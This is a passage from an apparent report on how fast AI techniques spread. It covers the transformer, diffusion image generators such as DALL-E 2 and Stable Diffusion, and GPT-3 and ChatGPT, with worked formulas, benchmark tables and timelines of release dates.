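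Fast simulators helped make these results possible. AlphaZero used the exact rules of chess to work out what each move would lead to, and the Atari emulator needed much less computing than the network playing the game. A robot that needed 44 million attempts at a task, at one minute each, would have to practise for 84 years. Its developers could shorten this by using many robots or a simulated one, but what a simulated robot learns works on a real one only where the simulation is accurate.

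Games also provide a clear score, such as a win or loss in chess, whereas no rule determines whether a manager made a good decision. But some games give rewards too rarely. In the hard games that Hosu and Rebedea chose, a program that starts with random moves hardly ever scores, so it has almost nothing to learn from. They avoided this problem by starting many of the training games from points that human players had already reached. Developers of language models later got clear scores by using programs and proofs that a computer can check.

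A method can spread faster than its uses. Self-play spread from DeepMind to a free superhuman Go program in under seven months, but a lack of simulators and scores slowed its use outside games. Such a delay is little comfort to an inventor, because by the time someone finds a simulator and a score for a valuable or dangerous task, many rivals may already have the method and the inventor may have no lead left.

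The delay could also be shorter for the kind of system LeCun wants. Its world model is a learned simulator, and its planner minimises the distance to a goal, which serves as a score. DeepMind took a step in this direction with AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which learned to play without being given the rules. If a new paradigm supplied its own simulator for everyday situations, a rival who copied it could use it almost immediately.

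## The transformer, from one translation paper to a general architecture

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind ChatGPT and nearly all other large language models. Eight researchers working at Google introduced it in June 2017 as a better way to translate text, and Google released working code a week later. Other groups were building on it within five months. The first widely used product took almost two years, and transformers took more than three to spread to images and biology. Microsoft says it was using transformers in web search half a year before Google announced that it was doing so.

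### Self-attention

The word "bank" means one thing near "river" and another near "loan". A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and *self-attention* adjusts each list according to the other words in the text. It does this by multiplying each word's list by learned weights to get three new lists, called the word's query, key and value. Queries and keys determine how much each word counts, and the values hold the information that gets mixed. The formula in Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), *Attention Is All You Need*, is

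$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the words, and $d_k$ is the length of each key. The softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

In an example with invented numbers, the phrase is "river bank flooded" and the query for "bank" is (1, 1). Each word's score is found by multiplying the query with that word's key, entry by entry, and adding the products.

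| Word | Key | Score | Score divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.58 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 | (5, 5) |
| flooded | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.28 | (10, 0) |

The new list for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.58 × (10, 0) + 0.14 × (5, 5) + 0.28 × (10, 0), or about (9.3, 0.7). If the first number stood for water and the second for money, the list would now favor the riverbank, where before it favored neither meaning. In a real network the numbers seldom have such clear meanings. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ matters because long keys produce large scores. Without the division, the softmax would put almost all the weight on one word, and training would then hardly change anything.

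The 2017 network ran eight of these calculations side by side in each attention layer, each with its own weights, so one could track grammatical structure while another linked "its" to the word it referred to. It used six blocks of layers to process the source sentence and six to produce the translation. Self-attention alone ignores word order, so the team added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

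### Why it trained faster

The best translation systems before 2017 were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each summary depends on the one before it, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in a row, however many chips are available. Self-attention compares all the words in parallel, which suits GPUs.

It also needs less arithmetic for short texts. Comparing $n$ words with one another, each represented by $d$ numbers, takes roughly $n^2d$ operations per layer, while a recurrent layer takes about $nd^2$. With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is 1.3 million operations against 13 million. For texts much longer than $d$ words, the recurrent layer needs fewer operations.

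The team tested the transformer on a standard set of news translations and scored it with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation. Higher scores are better.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute, English–German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent network | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, Facebook's convolutional network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
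| Best earlier combination of several networks | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

After twelve hours of training on eight GPUs, the base model beat every earlier system at translating into German, using about a seventh of the computation of GNMT. It did worse than the older systems at translating into French. The big model beat the earlier systems in both languages, though in German it used as much computation as GNMT. Its French score is a little uncertain, since Vaswani and colleagues give it as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another.

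The speed-up applies to training, when the correct translation is already available and the network can learn from all its words at once. In use, a transformer still writes one word at a time.

### Sixteen months in machine translation

On 19 June 2017 Google released Tensor2Tensor, the software the team had used. *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* (Kaiser, 2017) reports that a small transformer trained for one day on one GPU scored 24.9 on German translation, slightly more than GNMT had scored with 96 GPUs in the same time. Anyone with a good gaming computer could now train a translation system about as good as Google's previous one.

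By November, researchers at the software company Salesforce and the University of Hong Kong had changed the transformer so that it wrote all the words of a translation at once, using an ordinary transformer as its teacher (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017, *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*). Their version responded about ten times faster than the ordinary one and scored as little as two BLEU points lower. The same month, another Salesforce team reported that its modified transformer scored half a point higher than Google's in German.

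The best count of how widely transformers had been adopted comes from the yearly news translation contest. In Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, the organisers sort the entries by approach: 29 used transformers, four used the older recurrent design with attention, three used statistical phrase matching, and two used hand-written rules. Transformers therefore made up about three quarters of the entries sixteen months after the transformer paper. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the share as "virtually all", which slightly overstates it. The University of Edinburgh, for example, still used recurrent networks for most of its language pairs. The count leaves out the commercial online translators that the organisers tested anonymously, because nobody outside those companies knew how they worked.

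Alibaba, Tencent, Microsoft and Facebook all entered transformer systems. Facebook, which had invented the rival convolutional system only a year earlier, came first in English–German with its transformer. Few teams needed Google's code by then, and many used Marian, OpenNMT or Sockeye, independent translation packages whose developers had added the transformer themselves.

Recurrent networks remained in use even though the transformer translated better. In October 2019, *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry test of computing speed, still included GNMT, a recurrent translation model, to represent the many applications that used such networks.

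### BERT and the search engines

OpenAI took the transformer beyond translation in June 2018. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, described a transformer now known as GPT-1. They trained it first to predict the next word and then refined it for particular tasks, the two stages now usual for language models. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors, co-wrote the paper.

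Google answered four months later with BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words in a text from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 used only the words before. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported the best results so far on eleven language tasks, with only one extra layer for each task. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced Google's release of the code on 2 November 2018. The release included trained weights, and Packt, a technical publisher, relayed Google's estimate that a user could turn them into a leading question-answering system in a few hours on one GPU.

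On 25 October 2019 Google announced that it was phasing BERT into its search engine, as Abril reported in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How* (2019). Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* describes the change as the biggest leap in search for five years, affecting one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In one of its examples, a Brazilian asks about a visa for the United States. The old system had overlooked the word "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil.

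Microsoft then said that its search engine, Bing, had been using large transformers since April. Search Engine Journal's *Bing is Now Utilizing BERT at a Larger Scale Than Google* put Bing about half a year ahead of Google. The date is Microsoft's own claim, made after Google's announcement, and it is unclear how many searches the April version covered. But if the date is right, Microsoft was using Google's published model in search within six months of its publication, while Google took a year.

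Much of the delay came from the cost of running BERT. Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* reports that even a cut-down BERT with three layers took 77 milliseconds per calculation on twenty processor cores, and web search needed millions of calculations a second. Engineers rewrote the model for GPUs, which let each machine handle about 800 times as many calculations, and Bing then ran it on more than 2,000 GPU machines. Google also had to use its newest AI chips in search for the first time. The published weights let Microsoft skip the research, but it still had to do engineering that only a few companies could afford at that scale.

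### Images, proteins and the present

In October 2020 Google researchers published the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each square as a word. When they trained it only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. Unlike a convolutional network, a transformer has to learn from examples that a pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. When they trained it on about 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. In December a Facebook team trained a competitive version on ImageNet alone, in under three days on one machine, which showed that other labs could compete without Google's private pictures.

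DeepMind used attention in AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and won the main contest in that field in November 2020. DeepMind published the full method and code in July 2021. By then, a University of Washington group had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group worked largely from what DeepMind had said at the contest's conference.

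In 2026 the transformer, with many changes, remains the standard design for large language models. Some developers replace part of the attention with layers that resemble recurrent ones and need less computation, because comparing every word with every other takes a lot of computation in long documents. The transformer may also remain in use even if another approach replaces LLMs. LeCun's group at Meta built its video world models from vision transformers, so rivals trying to copy a successor of that kind would already know how to build many of its parts.

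### The five dates and three different speeds

| Date | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal result | By 23 May 2017 | Google's first patent filing |
| Disclosure | 12 June 2017 | The paper |
| First match | November 2017 | Salesforce's modified transformer |
| First rival deployment | By July 2018 | ModernMT's commercial translation service |
| Wide availability | 19 June 2017 | Google's code |

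Google's lead time was about fourteen months, much the same as AlexNet's. ModernMT, a small translation company, described its service as transformer-based in its entry to the 2018 contest, though another company may have switched earlier without saying so. The system became widely available before anyone else matched it because Google gave it away early.

Outside researchers were using the transformer after five months at most. Bing, the earliest rival product here with a mass audience, followed after 22 months. The architecture took 40 months to compete with the best convolutional networks at recognising images, and longer to replace them in ordinary use. The earlier dates matter most for a safety-minded inventor, because inventors lose any say over who uses a technique long before it dominates several fields.

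### What Google kept

The US patent office granted Google a patent on the transformer in October 2019. The patent did not stop OpenAI, Microsoft or Facebook from building their own transformers. Google had also released its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users of the code permission to use any patents it depends on. A company that wanted to use patents to force safety standards on its rivals would need to withhold that permission and sue.

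Google also lost all eight inventors. Illia Polosukhin had left by the time the paper came out, and the others had left by 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded the language-model company Cohere, Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, and Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI before returning to Google in 2024. These departures helped Google's competitors, but they can't explain the transformer's early spread. It was already standard in translation by 2018, and most of the departures came later.

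Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that nobody can keep ideas such as the transformer to themselves, so the advantage goes to whoever has the chips and engineers and puts systems into use fastest. In search, for example, Google had as many chips and engineers as anyone, as well as the transformer's inventors, but still appears to have put the transformer into use later than Microsoft. Google also held back its own chatbots until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

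### Would secrecy have bought time?

A safety-minded inventor of the transformer would probably have had some time before others developed it, though not many years. Attention was already public. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added it to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015), from Stanford, reported a gain of five BLEU points from it. Several groups were also trying to eliminate slow word-by-word reading. Facebook's ConvS2S, published a month before the transformer, had already done so with convolutions and, like the transformer, marked each word's position with added numbers. Salesforce researchers published work using self-attention that same month. Two of them, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher, brought that experience to the team that extended the transformer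 in November.

Nobody else had published a translation system that relied on self-attention alone. This was a real leap, and the details mattered. The translation score fell by 0.9 points when each layer used one attention calculation instead of eight. Rivals might also have stayed content with recurrent networks for a while. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* notes that in 2018 some of the transformer's inventors improved a recurrent network until it translated better than the original transformer. But they used techniques from the transformer, and rivals would not have had those techniques if the transformer had been kept secret.

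With so many groups this close, an extra year seems a reasonable guess, and five years seems very unlikely. Google would also have had to keep its researchers, since any one of the inventors could have left and explained the design to a competitor in an afternoon.

It is also unclear what safety work Google would have done with the extra year. In 2017 the transformer was a translation program, and its inventors said they planned to try it on images, audio and video. The abilities that now worry people appeared only after OpenAI and others had trained much larger versions on much more text, and by then the inventors had lost their lead. LeCun and his colleagues are better placed in this respect, because they have guardrails in mind from the start. But if the decisive invention looks as harmless as a better translator, its inventors may publish it before anyone thinks to ask for a delay.

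## Diffusion models and open image generators, 2020 to 2022

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the idea in 2015, but few people used it for the next five years. In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that turns a written description into a convincing picture. Unlike the inventors of AlexNet and the transformer, OpenAI worried about misuse from the start and gave only a few people access at first. Less than five months later, anyone could download a similar program called Stable Diffusion for free.

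### Learning to remove noise

Training starts by spoiling good pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, scaled every colour value in a picture to between −1 and 1 and mixed in random numbers:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps of noise, and $\epsilon$ is a fresh set of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. The amount of noise added at each step, $\beta_s$, rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At step 500, the formula multiplies the picture by about 0.28 and the noise by about 0.96. If a bright spot has a value of 0.8 and its random number is −0.5, its new value is 0.28 × 0.8 − 0.96 × 0.5, or about −0.26, which is darker than mid-grey. By step 1,000, almost nothing of the picture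 remains.

The network sees the noisy picture and the step number and has to guess the noise. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of the guess:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess and the average runs over random pictures, steps and noise. To do this well, the network has to learn what pictures usually look like, since otherwise it can't tell which part of the mixture is noise.

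To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000, each time computing

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

The bracket subtracts a small part of the guessed noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$, except at the final step. The program can't remove all the noise at once, because countless pictures could lie under the same noise and the network's best single guess would be a blurry average of them. With small steps, broad shapes appear first and details last. But each picture takes 1,000 runs of the network. Ho's team needed five minutes to make 128 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, on hardware similar to eight GPUs.

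### The five slow years

The idea behind diffusion models came from statistical physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) tried it on a spiral of points, handwritten digits, textures such as tree bark, and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and they released their code. But five years later, Ho and his co-authors wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could produce high-quality pictures.

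Most of the attention went to *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), invented in 2014. In a GAN, one network makes pictures, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve by competing. GANs produced sharp pictures in a single run, but they were hard to train and their pictures tended to have too little variety.

Researchers compare image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 diffusion model scored 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of the best GAN that also worked without category labels. On larger pictures of bedrooms it scored 4.90, much worse than a GAN's 2.65.

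Much of the improvement came from the simpler training loss shown above. With the loss derived directly from the theory, the same CIFAR-10 model scored a worse 13.51. The team also used a better network, with self-attention layers and the transformer's way of marking position, and drew on closely related work that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had published in 2019. The CIFAR-10 model trained in under eleven hours, so a shortage of computing power probably explains little of the wait. It seems more likely that few people tried to improve diffusion models while their pictures looked poor and GANs were doing well.

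### Better than GANs, and cheaper

Diffusion models improved quickly after 2020. In May 2021, eleven months after Ho's paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet, compared with 6.95 for the best GAN. Dhariwal and Nichol both worked at OpenAI, which released the code. They used *guidance*, in which a second network that recognises objects nudges each step towards the desired category. This makes the pictures more convincing but less varied.

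In December 2021 OpenAI's *GLIDE* generated images from written descriptions instead of categories. It had 3.5 billion weights, including those of a transformer that processed the text, according to *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024). To guide the picture towards the text, the program estimated the noise with and without the description, then exaggerated the difference.

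These models needed a lot of computing power because every step had to process every pixel. The same month, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues in Munich and Heidelberg described a way to avoid this in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). They first trained a separate network to compress pictures and restore them. The diffusion model then works only on the compressed version, and the restoring network turns the result into pixels in a single run. Little is lost, because most of the data in a picture describes detail that people can't see.

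Shrinking each side of the picture by a factor of 4 to 16 worked well, although even mild compression can lose fine detail that some uses need. Training was slow with hardly any compression. Shrinking by a factor of 32 lost too much information, and quality soon stopped improving.

| Model, ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels | Training, in days on one V100 GPU | FID | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
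| OpenAI's guided model of May 2021 | 962 | 4.59 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's model with a separate enlarging stage | 349 | 3.85 | Not reported |
| Latent diffusion | 271 | 3.60 | 0.4 |

The German team's model needed less than a third of the training time of OpenAI's guided model and made pictures about six times as fast. It needed only about a fifth less training time than the version in the middle row, which also did some of its work at a smaller size. These ratios are approximate because the team trained on a newer chip and converted the time.

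### From DALL-E 2 to a free download

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2, which relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI network that gives a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The first model in DALL-E 2 turns a caption into the list that CLIP would give a matching picture. A diffusion model then draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels from that list, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024.

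Google announced Imagen seven weeks later. It uses a large language model trained only on text to process the description. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports that human raters in Google's own tests preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. Google also withheld its model, citing the risk of misuse. Midjourney, a small company that published little about its methods, opened its image generator to the public in July.

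| Date in 2022 | Event | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI presents DALL-E 2 | A small group of trusted users |
| 23 May | Google presents Imagen | Nobody outside Google |
| 12 July | Midjourney opens its test version | Anyone who signed up |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts a paid test version | People from the waiting list, in batches |
| 22 August | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | Anyone, by download |
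| 28 September | OpenAI ends the waiting list | Anyone who signed up |

Stable Diffusion is a larger latent diffusion model. Rombach's group built it with the company Runway, and Stability AI, a London start-up, provided the computing power. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the first version trained for 237,000 steps on small pictures and then 194,000 steps on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, all from LAION, a public collection of links to captioned images. Compression shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight, so the diffusion model handles about 16,000 numbers per picture instead of 786,000.

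Training took 150,000 hours on A100 chips according to the model card, a figure that Stability AI's *stable-diffusion* page repeats. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said that the team had used 256 chips and that the training would cost $600,000 at market prices. With that many chips, it would take about 24 days. The $600,000 probably leaves out earlier experiments, but hundreds of companies could have afforded it. Running the finished model needed only a graphics card with about 10 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers already had.

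### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI never released DALL-E 2's weights, so everyone had to use the model through its website. On 18 May 2022, OpenAI announced that it would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). The rules banned violent, adult and political pictures. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, filters checked text and uploaded pictures, and people and software watched for misuse.

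OpenAI set stricter rules for faces. At first it blocked realistic faces altogether because it feared that people would use fake pictures of celebrities and politicians for fraud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says that the company also rejected both uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to imitate public figures.

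Before release, OpenAI removed about 5% of the training data to keep out violent and sexual pictures, and tested the filter by training one GLIDE model with it and one without. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that the filtered model produced much less explicit material, but that the filter also made it more biased. An inventor with enough time can find and correct such a side effect, but may never look for it if rushed.

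OpenAI's system flagged 0.05% of the first three million pictures made by DALL-E 2's early users as possible violations, and reviewers confirmed 30% of those, or about 450 pictures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway*. The rate is low, but OpenAI had chosen these users for their trustworthiness, and the count leaves out any violations the system missed.

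Stable Diffusion came out four and a half months after DALL-E 2. It also made pictures from written descriptions, though the pictures were smaller and it was probably worse at handling complicated descriptions. Hugging Face notes that its licence prohibited certain harmful uses. The standard software also blanked out explicit pictures, but users could turn this filter off by editing the code on their own computers. From then on, OpenAI's rules protected the public only from people who used OpenAI's website. Rombach and his colleagues had warned that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier to produce and that deepfakes harm women in particular, but they also wanted to open the field to people without large budgets.

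OpenAI loosened its own restrictions over the same months. It allowed realistic faces of people who don't exist, after adding measures to block the faces of public figures. In May it had been admitting at most a thousand people a week, but when it started the paid version in July, it planned to invite a million within weeks. In September, after Stable Diffusion's release, it let users edit photographs of real people and then dropped the waiting list. OpenAI credited better safety systems. Competition probably played some part in the September changes, but it can't explain the July expansion, which came before anyone could download Stable Diffusion. OpenAI also kept its filters. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, lists refusals by ChatGPT and automatic checks on the user's text for the successor model.

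More secrecy about DALL-E 2 would probably have gained OpenAI little. The method behind Stable Diffusion was public more than three months before DALL-E 2, and OpenAI's team had borrowed a training trick from it. A later version of Rombach's paper adds a text-to-image model with an FID score of 12.63 on a standard set of photographs, close to GLIDE's 12.24. Ramesh and his co-authors judged DALL-E 2's pictures to be about as good as GLIDE's, though more varied. FID doesn't always match human preferences, but the scores suggest that Rombach's German group was close behind before DALL-E 2 drew wide publicity. OpenAI and Google both chose to wait, but one organisation that disagreed was enough to end the delay.

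### The five dates, slow and fast

| Date | Diffusion as a method | Pictures of DALL-E 2's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Internal result | By March 2015 | By 6 April 2022 |
| Disclosure | March 2015 | 6 April 2022 |
| First match | June 2020, Ho's paper | 23 May 2022, Imagen |
| First rival deployment | By April 2022, DALL-E 2 | 12 July 2022, Midjourney |
| Wide availability | 2015, open code | 22 August 2022, Stable Diffusion |

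OpenAI's lead with DALL-E 2 was a little over three months, or four and a half if Midjourney's more stylised pictures don't count as comparable. Both figures are minimums because they count from disclosure, but they are still much shorter than the roughly fourteen months for AlexNet and the transformer, partly because DALL-E 2 was a late step in a line of published work. A free generator appeared 26 months after Ho's paper, which first made the method look promising.

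The first column shows a lead of about seven years, but that figure would be misleading for planning. The 2015 team's method was free to use but made poor pictures, and other people found the changes that made it powerful. The team could have thought about forged photographs in advance, but it had no system on which to test a filter. The method has since spread to video, protein design and weather forecasting (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*). An inventor who wants to use such quiet years for safety would have to recognise early what the idea could become, and the people who improve it later may have different priorities.

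## GPT-3, ChatGPT and the rivals that followed

OpenAI published GPT-3, a large language model, in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model within seven months, but outsiders could not get the weights of a model similar to GPT-3 for about two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot made from GPT-3's successors, on 30 November 2022, and rivals released competing chatbots in less than four months. Rivals were quicker the second time because several of them already had a suitable model and had chosen not to release it.

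### What made GPT-3 different

GPT-3 is a transformer that learns, as GPT-1 did, by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the network thought had a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6.

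GPT-3's main novelty was its size. It has 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 14,000 times what Google used to train the big translation transformer of 2017. OpenAI had some reason to expect the extra compute to help. In January 2020 its researchers had reported that the loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%.

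GPT-3 could also learn a new task from its input, without the extra training that GPT-1 needed for each one. If a user typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually translate the fourth word into French, without any change to its weights.

### Cottier's case studies

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is the most detailed account of how GPT-3 spread. Its author, Ben Cottier, studied nine models, including GPT-3 itself, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. He had to decide which models were similar enough to count. In Cottier's *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a "GPT-3-like model" must meet three conditions:

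- It learned by predicting the next token, from roughly as much text as the known scaling results call for.
- It uses all its weights for every token, whereas some large models switch on only a part at a time.
- Its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's.

Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, because developers can waste it, so Cottier also compared test scores. He set a stricter standard for replications, which had to have the same architecture as the original, start from random weights, and score within 2% of it on the same benchmarks.

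By these standards, DeepMind had a better model in December 2020, the 280-billion-weight Gopher, but revealed it only a year later. Meta was the first to successfully copy GPT-3 itself, publishing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B. Their developers had wanted to improve on GPT-3 or adapt it, for example to Korean or Chinese, and none released the weights widely.

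| Cottier's estimate (90% interval) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All computing, including failed attempts | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

He counted the core teams from the contributions listed in the papers and gives the counts a margin of about 50% either way.

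Meta's final run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's, mostly because chips had improved. The newer chips could do about 2.5 times as many operations per second at a similar rental price, and the two companies' reported figures suggest that Meta kept its chips busy for over twice as much of the time. Together, these differences account for a more than fivefold saving. A rival trying to copy GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 would have paid much more than $1.7 million.

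OPT-175B barely passed the test, scoring about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier later wrote that if he started the project again, he probably would not count it as a successful replication, and users generally found it worse at practical tasks. A true copy therefore probably took longer than 23 months. The 23-month figure is also a poor measure of what the strongest rivals could do, since DeepMind and Google had both built better models by then.

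### What slowed the spread and what sped it up

Cottier ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and expertise in training large models as the second. He estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81 times. Training text cost little, and published papers supplied most of the ideas. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to copy GPT-3, got free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, but not enough. Its best model used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and performed significantly worse than GPT-3.

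Expertise and money could partly replace each other. Cottier thinks that with a total computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3, because little money would have been left for mistakes. With about $10 million, a team could have afforded some failures, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough.

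The three things that helped most, in his order, were publicity about what GPT-3 could do, donated computing, and free software for training large models. An international group of researchers used donated computing to train BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, with a grant of €3 million. The most useful free software was Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which Meta used for OPT-175B and the BLOOM team used for its model.

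Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers, but Cottier thinks they weren't convinced that scaling up a language model would be so useful. Judging mainly by the trend in training compute, he estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with an interval of 5 to 17 months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the company had already been enlarging its language models, but that GPT-3 gave the work an organisational push. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no great surprise. GPT-3 probably moved both companies forward by some months, though how many is guesswork.

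OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post, and web searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak for six weeks. Searches shot up in July 2020, after early users posted examples of the model writing working computer code. Something similar happened with ChatGPT two years later, on a much larger scale.

### Chatbots that stayed inside the laboratories

Google had been developing chatbots for years. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a much larger one, LaMDA, in May 2021. LaMDA has 137 billion weights, and Cottier counts the version before its training for conversation as a GPT-3-like model. For each turn, LaMDA writes several possible replies, discards any that it rates as unsafe, and ranks the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they are. Someone copying LaMDA could remove the safety step and still have a working chatbot, just as they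 could remove the guardrails from LeCun's planner and still have a working planner.

Google published LaMDA's method in January 2022 but did not release the model. From August 2022 it let small groups try a few narrow demonstrations. In December, after ChatGPT's release, its executives told staff that Google had to move more carefully than a start-up because people trust its answers and wrong ones would damage its reputation, a reason that is partly about safety and partly about business. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had already left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022.

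Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with a promise to put safety first. Several of them had led the work on GPT-3, so the company's quick progress is weak evidence of how fast outsiders could have caught up. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

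OpenAI also had what it needed to build a chatbot. It had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, and outside developers could already pay to use closely related models. According to a June 2026 Reuters report, reprinted by Inside Retail, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The report relies on unnamed people, but Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* also quotes an account in which Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market while some employees worried that the product was unfinished.

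Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a big success. Willison (2023) quotes a report that employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users after five days. According to the same report, many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. Willison (2025) recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said, "None of us were that enamored by it."

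### Four months of releases

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Anyone who signed up |
| 7 February 2023 | Bing Chat, Microsoft | People from a waiting list |
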